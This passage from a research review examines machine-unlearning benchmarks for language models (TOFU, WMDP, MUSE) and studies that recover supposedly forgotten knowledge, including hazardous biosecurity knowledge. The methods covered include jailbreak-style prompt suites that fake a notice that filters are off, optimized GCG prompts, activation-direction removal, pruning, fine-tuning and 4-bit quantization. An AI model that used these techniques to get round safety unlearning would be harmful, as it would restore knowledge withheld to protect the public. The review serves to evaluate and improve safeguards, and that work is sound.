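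Thaker and colleagues then ran the test on the 10% set, scoring only the answers about retained authors. ECO and the "I don't know" baseline did well when those questions were asked alone but much worse when they were asked in pairs, mostly because the models refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent was stable, though its scores were lower to begin with. These results are stronger evidence of hidden damage to utility than of shallow forgetting, since the scores exclude leaks about forgotten authors. Thaker and colleagues also ran the two TOFU baselines for only one pass of unlearning, compared with five in the original paper.

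In the second experiment, Thaker and colleagues tested a deliberately silly solution. They left the target model unchanged and added a filter that searched each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and replaced the answer with an apology if it found one. The filter blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% sets and 99.7% on the 10% set, where it missed one that gave only a surname. It let through every retain question. The method doesn't get a perfect score under TOFU's rules, because a model that always apologizes has no meaningful truth ratio and doesn't behave like the retrained model. But the experiment shows how easily a method can exploit the dataset's regular structure without removing any knowledge from the model.

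The other experiments used WMDP, whose retain questions come from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each retain question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that the models had unlearned. The original model's accuracy generally rose. With RMU, the unlearning method released with WMDP, accuracy fell 28% overall and nearly 30% on college biology. A version of RMU that added adversarial training from Sheshadri and colleagues did worse than random guessing in every category.

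They also found that ECO's classifier relied on a line the WMDP testing software added before each question to name its subject. The names of harmless subjects tended to include the word "college". With that line removed, the classifier was right only 37% of the time. They trained another classifier on half of the test questions. Without any change to the underlying model, it reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in the other half to 31.7%, compared with 31.2% for RMU and 25% for chance.

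### Eight attack suites on the 1% task

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, attacked models that had passed TOFU's test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors and applied four methods to the 1% set: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. Two of the researchers had helped to develop AltPO. Forget quality ranged from 0.765 for RMU to 0.999 for SimNPO, all far above the threshold.

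A second language model then wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, rated each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

| Attack suite | Approach | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Tells the model to act as an unrestricted assistant | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
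| Authority | Says the answer is for academic research | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| System injection | Adds a fake notice that filters are off | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct | Asks for a full answer based on training data | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical | Imagines a world where all information is free | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | Asks about possible answers | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
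| Structured reasoning | Asks for an organized explanation | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Completion | Presents an encyclopedia entry to fill in | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average | All eight suites taken together | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The "unprotected base model", presumably the target model, averaged 87.5%. On this measure, unlearning had very little effect, which the forget quality scores had not shown.

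A misleading prompt was enough to recover some answers that are hard to explain as guesses. A model unlearned with AltPO correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and one unlearned with NPO reproduced a whole sentence about how the professions of Abilov's parents had shaped his style. In these cases, the models had failed to forget the information.

The percentages are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten replies without seeing the judge's ratings, and the two agreed on seven. In one of the other three, a SimNPO model said Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist. Both occupations were wrong, but the judge rated the reply 0.739. In another, an RMU model described Abilov as an expert on computer programming, and the reply scored 0.213, just above the 0.2 cutoff for a successful attack. A similar RMU reply about programming books scored 0.189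 and counted as a failed attack. Replies that reveal nothing can therefore fall on either side of the cutoff, which may have inflated RMU's high figures in particular.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), whose attack procedure the study adapted, reports lower leak rates with a stricter judge. Using the 10% set and a smaller model, it found leaks on 0 to 4.75% of plain questions and 8.25 to 60% after automated rewording. These results support the same conclusion about shallow forgetting, but the leak rates vary much more between methods.

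Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) overlapped enough with the true answer to count as leaks. This test used word overlap instead of a judge, so the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly. In six of the seven languages, all four methods had identical leak rates, which suggests that the few matches depended more on the questions than on the unlearning.

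The study's biggest gap is that it gives no attack score for the retrained model. This matters because the answers to many TOFU questions can be partly guessed. The study's main example of a successful attack is a reply that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is easy to guess from his name. Another question asks how Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work, and the human checker counted a generic reply about LGBTQ+ themes as a partial leak. A model that had never seen either author could have given both answers. If the retrained model scored 20% under the same prompts, the results would be strong evidence that the unlearned models had kept the knowledge, but if it scored 60%, much of the apparent leakage would be guesswork. The researchers already needed a retrained model to compute forget quality, so they could have run the same attacks on it.

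## WMDP: three recovery tests in the original paper and what outsiders found

WMDP is a benchmark for removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Models learn this knowledge in pretraining, so there is no model retrained without it to compare with. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random guessing as the standard for successful forgetting. The paper also introduced a forgetting method, RMU, and tested three ways to recover the knowledge. Linear probes and an optimized-prompt attack failed, but fine-tuning worked. Four outside studies soon tested RMU or a closely related method.

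### The questions and the forget set

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version, from March 2024, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The conference version has 3,668: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

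A public exam on how to make a bioweapon would itself be a hazard, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The question writers also removed 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for the more sensitive knowledge, at least where multiple-choice questions can measure it.

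The forget set contains text on the same subjects as the questions, but methods may not train on the questions themselves. It consists of biology papers that the question writers had used and passages from GitHub about offensive hacking. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. They also collected ordinary biology and computing texts as retain sets, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles. They reasoned that text too similar to the forget set can reteach the model the same knowledge.

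### How RMU works

TOFU's baselines change how probable the model finds an answer. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the activations partway through the network instead. Zephyr-7B passes every token through 32 layers, and each layer works on the list of numbers that the previous one produced. RMU trains the model so that, on hazardous text, this list becomes large and meaningless at one chosen layer. The training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

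*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens *t* in the forget set

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* in the retain set

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + α · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

Here *h*<sub>new</sub> is the activations of the model in training at the chosen layer, and *h*<sub>old</sub> is those of the target model at the same layer. The vector *u* is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number *c* sets the target size of the scrambled activations, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

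Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the target model represents a word in a virology paper as (0.3, −0.2), *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 6.5. The forget loss pulls the word's activations toward (3.9, 5.2), a vector about 18 times as long as the original. It pulls every other word in the paper toward the same point, so the later layers can't distinguish between them. The retain loss keeps the activations for a word in a Wikipedia article where they were.

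In Zephyr, Li and colleagues applied the losses at layer 7 and trained only layers 5, 6 and 7. In Yi-34B, a larger model, they used layers 13 to 15. Restricting training this way saves memory, but it also leaves all the other layers with the weights they had in the target model, including the hazardous knowledge stored in them.

The first version of the paper used a slightly different method, CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text toward those of a "novice" in the subject. Later experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one.

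### Scores against the baseline methods

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training toward random answers and a KL term that keeps outputs on other text close to the original model's. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

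| Zephyr-7B | Target model | RMU | SCRUB | SSD | LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 59.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 1.43 | 5.48 | 1.00 |

MMLU is the general exam from the previous section, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. RMU did far better than the other methods, which removed less knowledge and did more damage to general ability. RMU brought both WMDP scores close to 25% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. On Yi-34B, it cut the biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%.

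The MMLU average covers 57 subjects, though, which obscures large losses in two of them. On MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory, Zephyr fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. On computer security it fell from 65% to 45%. On college biology it lost only five points. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removes too much knowledge closely related to its target.

### The three recovery tests and where the results appeared

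Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of the unlearned models on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half. No probe did much better than chance. They concluded that RMU had altered the models enough to prevent recall, rather than just hiding the information.

The optimized-prompt attack used GCG, a program that optimizes a prompt by swapping tokens in text added to it. Li and colleagues ran it on Yi-34B with one biology question and one cybersecurity question, both reworded so that the original model would refuse them. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. The sample is very small, and the paper presents the experiment as qualitative.

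The relearning attack fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and the model's WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. This run used Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, and the questions and method from the initial release. There was no equivalent run for biology. Because the attack trained on the forget set itself, some of the gain may have been new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

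The probes and the prompt attack appear in the main text with charts, and Li and colleagues cite both in the introduction as evidence that the forgetting is robust. The fine-tuning result appears in an appendix. In the main text, they write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. They refer readers to the appendix and say that fine-tuning an unlearned model falls outside their threat model, the kind of adversary they set out to stop. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune first and apply unlearning just before it serves the model.

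This argument is reasonable for such a company, because RMU takes little enough compute to repeat for every customer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, needed only about 20 minutes on one graphics card for a model of roughly Zephyr's size. But the company has to unlearn after each customer's fine-tuning. If it unlearns its model once and then sells fine-tuning on the result, a customer could recover the forgotten knowledge, as the appendix shows. Li and colleagues also say that the argument doesn't cover models that people can download, and they released their own RMU models for download.

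It also doesn't explain why the probes went in the main text and the fine-tuning in an appendix, since a customer who can only send prompts can't read a model's activations either. Li and colleagues ran the probes because a model's answers to questions can't settle whether the knowledge is gone. Fine-tuning is also evidence on that question, and it suggested the opposite of what the probes did.

### Subtracting the noise

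In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai posted *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the result of a few days' work on the released Zephyr model. They gave hazardous prompts to the models from before and after unlearning and compared the activations. These diverged sharply right after layer 7, where the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger. RMU seemed to flood the network with what they called "junk" whenever a prompt touched on a hazardous subject.

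Junk in the activations is easy to remove if it always points in the same direction. Arditi and Chughtai averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations to get one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then ran the unlearned model while removing the component of its activations along those directions. The model wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the points it had lost on WMDP biology and 45% of those it had lost on cybersecurity. Applying the biology recovery rate to the original paper's figures would put the biology score at roughly 54%.

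They took the rest of the gap as a sign that part of the forgetting went deeper. The repaired model was fluent but still answered some questions differently from the original. They guessed that RMU had repurposed neurons that used to help with hazardous subjects to produce junk, so removing the junk didn't restore what those neurons had contributed. A preliminary check of this idea was inconclusive.

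The original fine-tuning result was easy to overlook. In the comments under the post, one of WMDP's creators thanked the pair and wrote that the paper had examined only probing and GCG. A later comment from the team pointed out that the paper had included the fine-tuning experiment. The first commenter also wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method.

### A wider set of attacks

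Two months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the same Zephyr model in more ways in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They consider unlearning for safety to have failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that has little or nothing to do with the forgotten knowledge.

They wanted to know whether unlearning is any harder to undo than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. So they also trained one version of Zephyr with NPO and another to refuse questions about the hazardous subjects. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their setup.

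| Recovery test | What the tester does | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks the questions normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens | Reads an answer from the activations of each layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimized prompt | Puts the same generated text before every question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning | Deletes a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
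| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology | Trains on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | Trains on 5 examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Direction removal | Deletes one direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Łucki and colleagues used Arditi and Chughtai's direction-removal method but computed a separate direction for each layer. With that change, the unlearned model scored as well as the original. Apparently, part of the forgetting had looked deep in July only because the earlier attack was too limited. One average direction per layer also holds far too little information to contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

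This strongest version of the attack needs the original model for comparison. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting hazardous and harmless text, they recovered between 52% and 55%. That would still be a serious failure for a downloadable model.

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in every test that intervened on the model or its prompt, and did better only under the logit lens. NPO resisted recovery better than RMU in every test except the logit lens, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper forgetting in it. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary biology examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge for all three methods.

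The cybersecurity results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 42.6% to 27.7%, and fine-tuning, direction removal and pruning each brought it back to nearly 42%. Łucki and colleagues put less weight on these figures because the initial gap was small.

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's creators, object that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. The objection applies to the fine-tuning run in the WMDP appendix, which used the whole cybersecurity forget set. It applies much less to fine-tuning on ten examples of ordinary biology, and has no obvious bearing on pruning or direction removal, which only remove things from the model. Other researchers have since tightened the fine-tuning test by removing duplicate questions from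 WMDP so that they could train on some facts and test on others. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used public medical articles instead.

### Why the probes and the first prompt attack found nothing

The probes in the original paper seem to have been accurate. Łucki and colleagues got nearly the same result with the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as the model's final output and reads off the most likely answer. Its accuracy on the RMU model stayed close to chance at every layer.

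Probes find no answer in the RMU model's activations, even though its weights still hold the knowledge, because a probe can detect only what the model computes while reading a particular question. In the original Zephyr, the right answer becomes readable around layer 19. In the RMU model, noise enters at layer 7, at the first hazardous term, and affects every token after it. The layers before the noise haven't computed the answer yet. The layers after it still have their original weights and could produce the answer from clean input, but they receive only noise.

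Direction removal subtracts the noise, and a little fine-tuning presumably teaches the model to stop producing it. Once the noise is gone, those later layers work as before. This also helps explain why the Harry Potter model failed its probe test while RMU passed. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model on which word to output, and much of the processing before the output seems to have survived.

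The noise also interfered with the original prompt attack, GCG. The attack added its text after the question, when the hazardous terms had already triggered the scrambling. Noise in the activations also misleads GCG's search, which uses them to select helpful swaps. Łucki and colleagues warn that any forgetting method based on noise can look robust to standard GCG for this reason.

Their adapted attack put the text before the question to try to keep the noise from starting. They optimized the text on six WMDP questions and then used it for the whole biology set, where the score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. Text fitted to six questions can't supply the answers to more than a thousand others, so this result doesn't depend much on the kind of negative control that Xu and colleagues ask for.

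It overstates what an attacker would get in practice. Some of the texts restored normal conversation, but the model's answers were then often wrong and overconfident. The texts that did best on multiple choice didn't necessarily make the model usable as an assistant.

Another experiment by Łucki and colleagues suggests that RMU reacts largely to particular words. Inserting stray characters throughout the questions made little difference to the score. But when they inserted the characters only where the model's activations showed the noise starting, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Thaker and colleagues had already found that adding the name of a virus to harmless questions lowered RMU's accuracy.

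### Rewording the questions

Doshi and Stickland limited most of their tests to what an ordinary user could do. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday words, rewrote the questions as poems, or put five solved exam questions on another subject before them. They applied these tests to RMU and LLMU, on Zephyr and Llama 3 8B.

Their abstract reports that simple rewording can raise accuracy more than tenfold, which is true of LLMU on Llama but misleading about RMU. The table shows the WMDP biology scores, with the best result from all the rewordings.

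| Model and method | Before unlearning | Plain questions | Best rewording | Accuracy on the plain questions it answered | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

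Several scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because Doshi and Stickland counted a question as wrong if the model didn't pick an option. Li and colleagues took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, so every question had an answer. Under the stricter rule, a model can score 3% without having forgotten much. Dividing the scores by the accuracy on answered questions implies that Llama with LLMU answered only about 5% of the plain questions and got most of those right. It answered about 77% of them when they were translated into Hindi, so the twelvefold rise in its score came from answering more questions.

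With RMU, the WMDP biology scores were between 21% and 29% even with the best rewording. Picking the best of many attempts would raise these scores somewhat even if the model were guessing. The simple prompts therefore recovered very little from RMU, which supports the original claim about people who can only send questions to a closed model. Rewording recovered more on Doshi and Stickland's own task, in which the models had to forget biology in general. Llama with RMU rose from 13.6% to 37.6% on that task, compared with 69.6% before unlearning.

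Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the models on ordinary web pages, which restored their scores to the levels from before unlearning (last column). In most cases, a tenth of the training was enough. They concluded that both methods teach the model a filter that makes it refuse harmful questions.

A later post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, searched WMDP models unlearned with six methods for a direction in the activations that controls refusal. It found a clear one in only one model, which used a variant of RMU, so "refuse" may be the wrong word for what unlearned models do. Plain RMU is better described as disrupting the model's processing, which affects the score similarly but produces gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

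### Whether a low WMDP score means that the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a low-scoring model that had this knowledge, and they found it without attacking the model. Three of them had also worked on the study by Łucki and colleagues.

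The model was trained with TAR (tamper attack resistance), a method other researchers had built to withstand fine-tuning. TAR first scrambles the activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does, and then trains the model to make the protection harder to remove. Its developers had applied it to Llama 3 8B and reported a biology score near 25%.

Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the chat format that Llama normally uses. The model replied in sentences that didn't always begin with a letter from A to D, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% by either count. The standard scoring uses only the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the reply, so it can miss knowledge when a model can no longer produce the right letter but can still give the answer in words.

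TAR's developers had meanwhile discovered that their retain set included biology text by mistake, and they released a corrected version. Its WMDP score didn't rise in the chat format, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions about basic biology. It also scored only 4.8% on a set of school-level math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. The model may do badly on WMDP partly because it does badly on many things. This damage was less apparent on MMLU, where its score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%.

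The corrected version hadn't lost the knowledge either. Fine-tuning it on the retain set alone, which was supposed to contain nothing about bioweapons, brought back most of its biology score. Qi and colleagues argue that this shouldn't be possible if a model has truly unlearned something. But a failed attack of this kind doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another attack might still recover it.

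TAR's developers had reported results for 28 attacks, nearly all of them variations on fine-tuning, and used the average as the headline figure. Qi and colleagues repeated three of these attacks five times each on the corrected version, changing only the random seed. The developers had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the other reached about 45%. In the repeated runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the original Llama's score.

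## MUSE: books, news articles and the effect of quantization

Like TOFU, MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests unlearning of knowledge that models learned through fine-tuning, so it can include the retrained model that WMDP lacks. It uses news articles and the Harry Potter novels instead of TOFU's invented biographies. Lee and colleagues released it in July 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference the following April. Its tests include membership inference, but none of them alter the unlearned model. In October 2024, another group ran MUSE's baselines, stored the resulting models at 4-bit precision, and found that much of the forgotten text came back.

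### The six criteria

Three of MUSE's six criteria cover what a person who asks for removal would want. The model shouldn't recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three matter to the company that runs the model. The model should remain useful, and the unlearning method should work on large forget sets and for several requests in a row.

To measure recitation, Lee and colleagues give the model the first *l* tokens of a passage *x* and compare its continuation with the real one:

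VerbMem = average of ROUGE(*f*(*x*<sub>1…*l*</sub>), *x*<sub>*l*+1…</sub>) over passages *x* in the forget set

ROUGE scores the words that two texts share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For knowledge, the same score compares the model's answer to a question *q* with the true answer *a*:

KnowMem = average of ROUGE(*f*(*q*), *a*) over question-answer pairs from the forget set

GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, and each answer had to appear word for word in the excerpt. One question is about the position the MP Stuart McDonald has taken, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that replies "The SNP's new leader" is wrong but scores about 75, because three of the four words match. This partial credit is one reason a model that never saw the articles still scores well above zero. MUSE measures utility with the same score on questions about the retain set.

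The leakage score relies on Min-K% Prob, the membership inference method from the 2023 audit of Microsoft's Harry Potter model. It looks at the least likely tokens in a passage, since a model tends to find even these fairly predictable in text it has trained on. Lee and colleagues summarize the results as an AUC. As they compute it, this is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks *less* familiar to the model than a random passage from the holdout set. The leakage score is then

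PrivLeak = (AUC<sub>unlearned</sub> − AUC<sub>retrained</sub>) / AUC<sub>retrained</sub>

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. If a method forgets too little, the forgotten articles might still look more familiar than unseen text nine times out of ten. That would be an AUC of 0.10 and a leakage score of (0.10 − 0.47) / 0.47, or −79%. A method that forgets too much could make the articles look stranger than unseen text. With an AUC of 0.94, its score would be (0.94 − 0.47) / 0.47, or +100%. In both cases, it is possible to tell that the articles were in the training data. A method passes if it scores between −5% and 5%.

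### The two corpora

For News, MUSE uses Llama-2-7B as the base model and BBC articles from after August 2023, which are too recent for the model to have seen in pretraining. For Books, it uses ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data didn't include the Harry Potter novels. A target model and a retrained model are fine-tuned from each base model.

The News forget set has 0.8 million tokens in the main experiments and 3.3 million in the scaling tests. The Books forget set has 1.1 million tokens, and another 0.6 million tokens of the novels serve as the holdout set. A table comparing MUSE with TOFU lists 3.3 million for Books, but this seems to be a mistake, because the detailed statistics list that figure for the enlarged News set. The claim that MUSE is 22 times as large as TOFU also relies on the 3.3 million figure. With 1.1 million tokens, the Books forget set is about seven times as large as TOFU's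 0.15 million.

The retain set for News consists of other BBC articles. For Books, it is a Harry Potter fan wiki, so an unlearning method has to make the model forget the novels while keeping encyclopedia-style knowledge of the same characters and spells. The methods train on a separate portion of the retain text, so they cannot optimize directly for the utility questions.

### The eight baselines

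Six of the baselines use either gradient ascent or NPO as the forgetting loss, alone or with one of two regularizers (extra terms that protect utility). The GDR regularizer (gradient descent on the retain set) comes from TOFU's gradient difference baseline, and KLR (the KL term on retain text) comes from its KL minimization baseline.

NPO adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* drops the preferred answers and treats everything in the forget set as rejected. If *r* is the probability of a passage under the current model divided by its probability under the target model, the loss is

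*L*<sub>NPO</sub> = (2/β) · average of log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>) over the forget set

MUSE sets β to 0.1. The derivative of the NPO loss with respect to a passage's log-probability is 2*r*<sup>β</sup> / (1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>), which measures how strongly training pushes that log-probability down. For gradient ascent, it is a constant 1. The two methods are equally strong at the start, when *r* is 1. NPO's value falls to 0.18 once the passage is 10<sup>10</sup> times less likely, which takes only a tenfold drop in probability on each of ten tokens, and to 0.02 at 10<sup>20</sup>.

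The seventh baseline, task vectors, trains the target model further on the forget set until the model overfits, then subtracts each weight's change from its value in the target model. If the extra training raises a weight from 0.20 to 0.23, its value in the unlearned model is 0.17.

The last baseline is called Who's Harry Potter but uses only part of the original method. It subtracts the reinforced model's excess from the next-token probabilities during generation, and it omits the generic replacements and the fine-tuning on new labels.

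### What the baselines scored

Each cell gives the News score first and the Books score second.

| Model | Text recited | Questions answered | Leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 59.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.2 / 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 28.9 | 0 / 0 | 55.0 / 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.2 / −25.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent + GDR | 4.9 / 0 | 31.0 / 0 | 108.1 / −26.5 | 27.3 / 10.7 |
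| Gradient ascent + KLR | 27.4 / 16.0 | 50.2 / 21.9 | −96.1 / −40.2 | 44.8 / 37.2 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 24.4 / −24.3 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO + GDR | 1.2 / 0 | 54.6 / 0 | 105.8 / −30.8 | 40.5 / 22.8 |
| NPO + KLR | 26.9 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 25.0 | −95.8 / −43.5 | 45.4 / 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 / 99.7 | 66.2 / 52.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.8 / 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 / 18.0 | 21.2 / 55.7 | 109.6 / 56.5 | 28.3 / 63.6 |

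Gradient ascent and NPO without a regularizer left models that couldn't recite any of the text to be forgotten or answer questions about it, but these models couldn't answer any other questions either. NPO's weakening penalty didn't prevent this. With a regularizer, most methods reduced recitation to about the retrained model's level or lower, but they also greatly reduced utility. Facts from the news articles were harder to remove. NPO with GDR almost never recited the articles but still scored 54.6 on questions about them.

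The paper's introduction describes task vectors as especially effective at removing memorization, but the table contradicts this. The method barely changed the model, which explains both the remaining memorization and the preserved utility. The simplified version of Who's Harry Potter stopped most recitation of the novels, but the model still answered questions about them almost as well as before.

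According to the abstract, only one method avoided severe privacy leakage. This must be plain gradient ascent, which scored 5.2% on News, just outside the passing range. Its model had zero utility, and it scored −25% on Books.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the News forget set in steps from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, applied the methods to four unlearning requests in a row. Utility fell in both experiments. They concluded that the methods weren't ready for practical use, so MUSE's own tests revealed serious failures. But they also described most methods as effective against memorization, which they had tested only by prompting the unlearned models without altering them further. They mention that a data owner might also care about probing a model's activations, which MUSE doesn't cover.

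The leakage scores gave some indication of shallow forgetting. On Books, both KLR methods had leakage scores of about −40%, nearer to the target model's −57.5% than to zero, which suggests that the models still recognized the novels. The same models appeared successful on the other two measures, coming close to the retrained model in recitation and scoring below it on questions.

### Rounding the weights

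Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did not set out to build an attack. The researchers wanted to know whether forgetting survives the quantization that companies routinely apply. They took MUSE's released target and retrained models, ran the six gradient ascent and NPO baselines at MUSE's learning rate, and tested the results at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. These are the Books scores for the methods with regularizers:

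| Model | Text: full | 8 bits | 4 bits | Questions: full | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 28.9 | – | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 34.2 |

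Quantizing the unlearned models to 8 bits had almost no effect. At 4 bits, three of the four models reproduced text from the novels nearly as well as the target model did at the same precision, without any further training or reworded prompts.

The abstract reports that methods with regularizers kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Adding up the recitation and question scores for both corpora reproduces these figures, but they have different denominators. The first is relative to the target model at full precision, and the second is relative to the target at 4 bits, which has lost some knowledge of its own. Measured against the full-precision target, the 83% would be 62%. The retrained models, which never saw the material, still score 34% at full precision and 44% at 4 bits, so zero is not the right baseline. A later table gives three of the Books models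 higher full-precision scores, which would raise the 21% to about 26%. The fairest summary is probably that unlearning still failed by a large margin at 4 bits, with unlearned models scoring 83% and retrained models 44%.

Quantization changed leakage scores even more abruptly. On News, the score for NPO with GDR went from 107%, which suggested too much forgetting, to −99.8%, which indicated as much leakage as in the target model. Dorna and colleagues later found that membership scores were among the least stable forgetting metrics under quantization.

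Plain gradient ascent still scored zero after 4-bit quantization, but only because the model was already useless. In this rerun, its privacy leakage on News was 40.4%, compared with 5.2% in MUSE, so the rerun did not reproduce the only result that came close to passing MUSE's privacy test.

Zhang and colleagues got similar News results with GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that use sample text to limit the damage to the model. For RMU on Books, the recitation score rose from 14.2 to 50.5 and utility rose from zero to 41.8. Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, where the knowledge comes from pretraining. The score on its questions about famous people was 76.4 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered it to 27.6, and 4-bit quantization raised it again to 49.3. With NPO, quantization raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

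### Why small changes disappear

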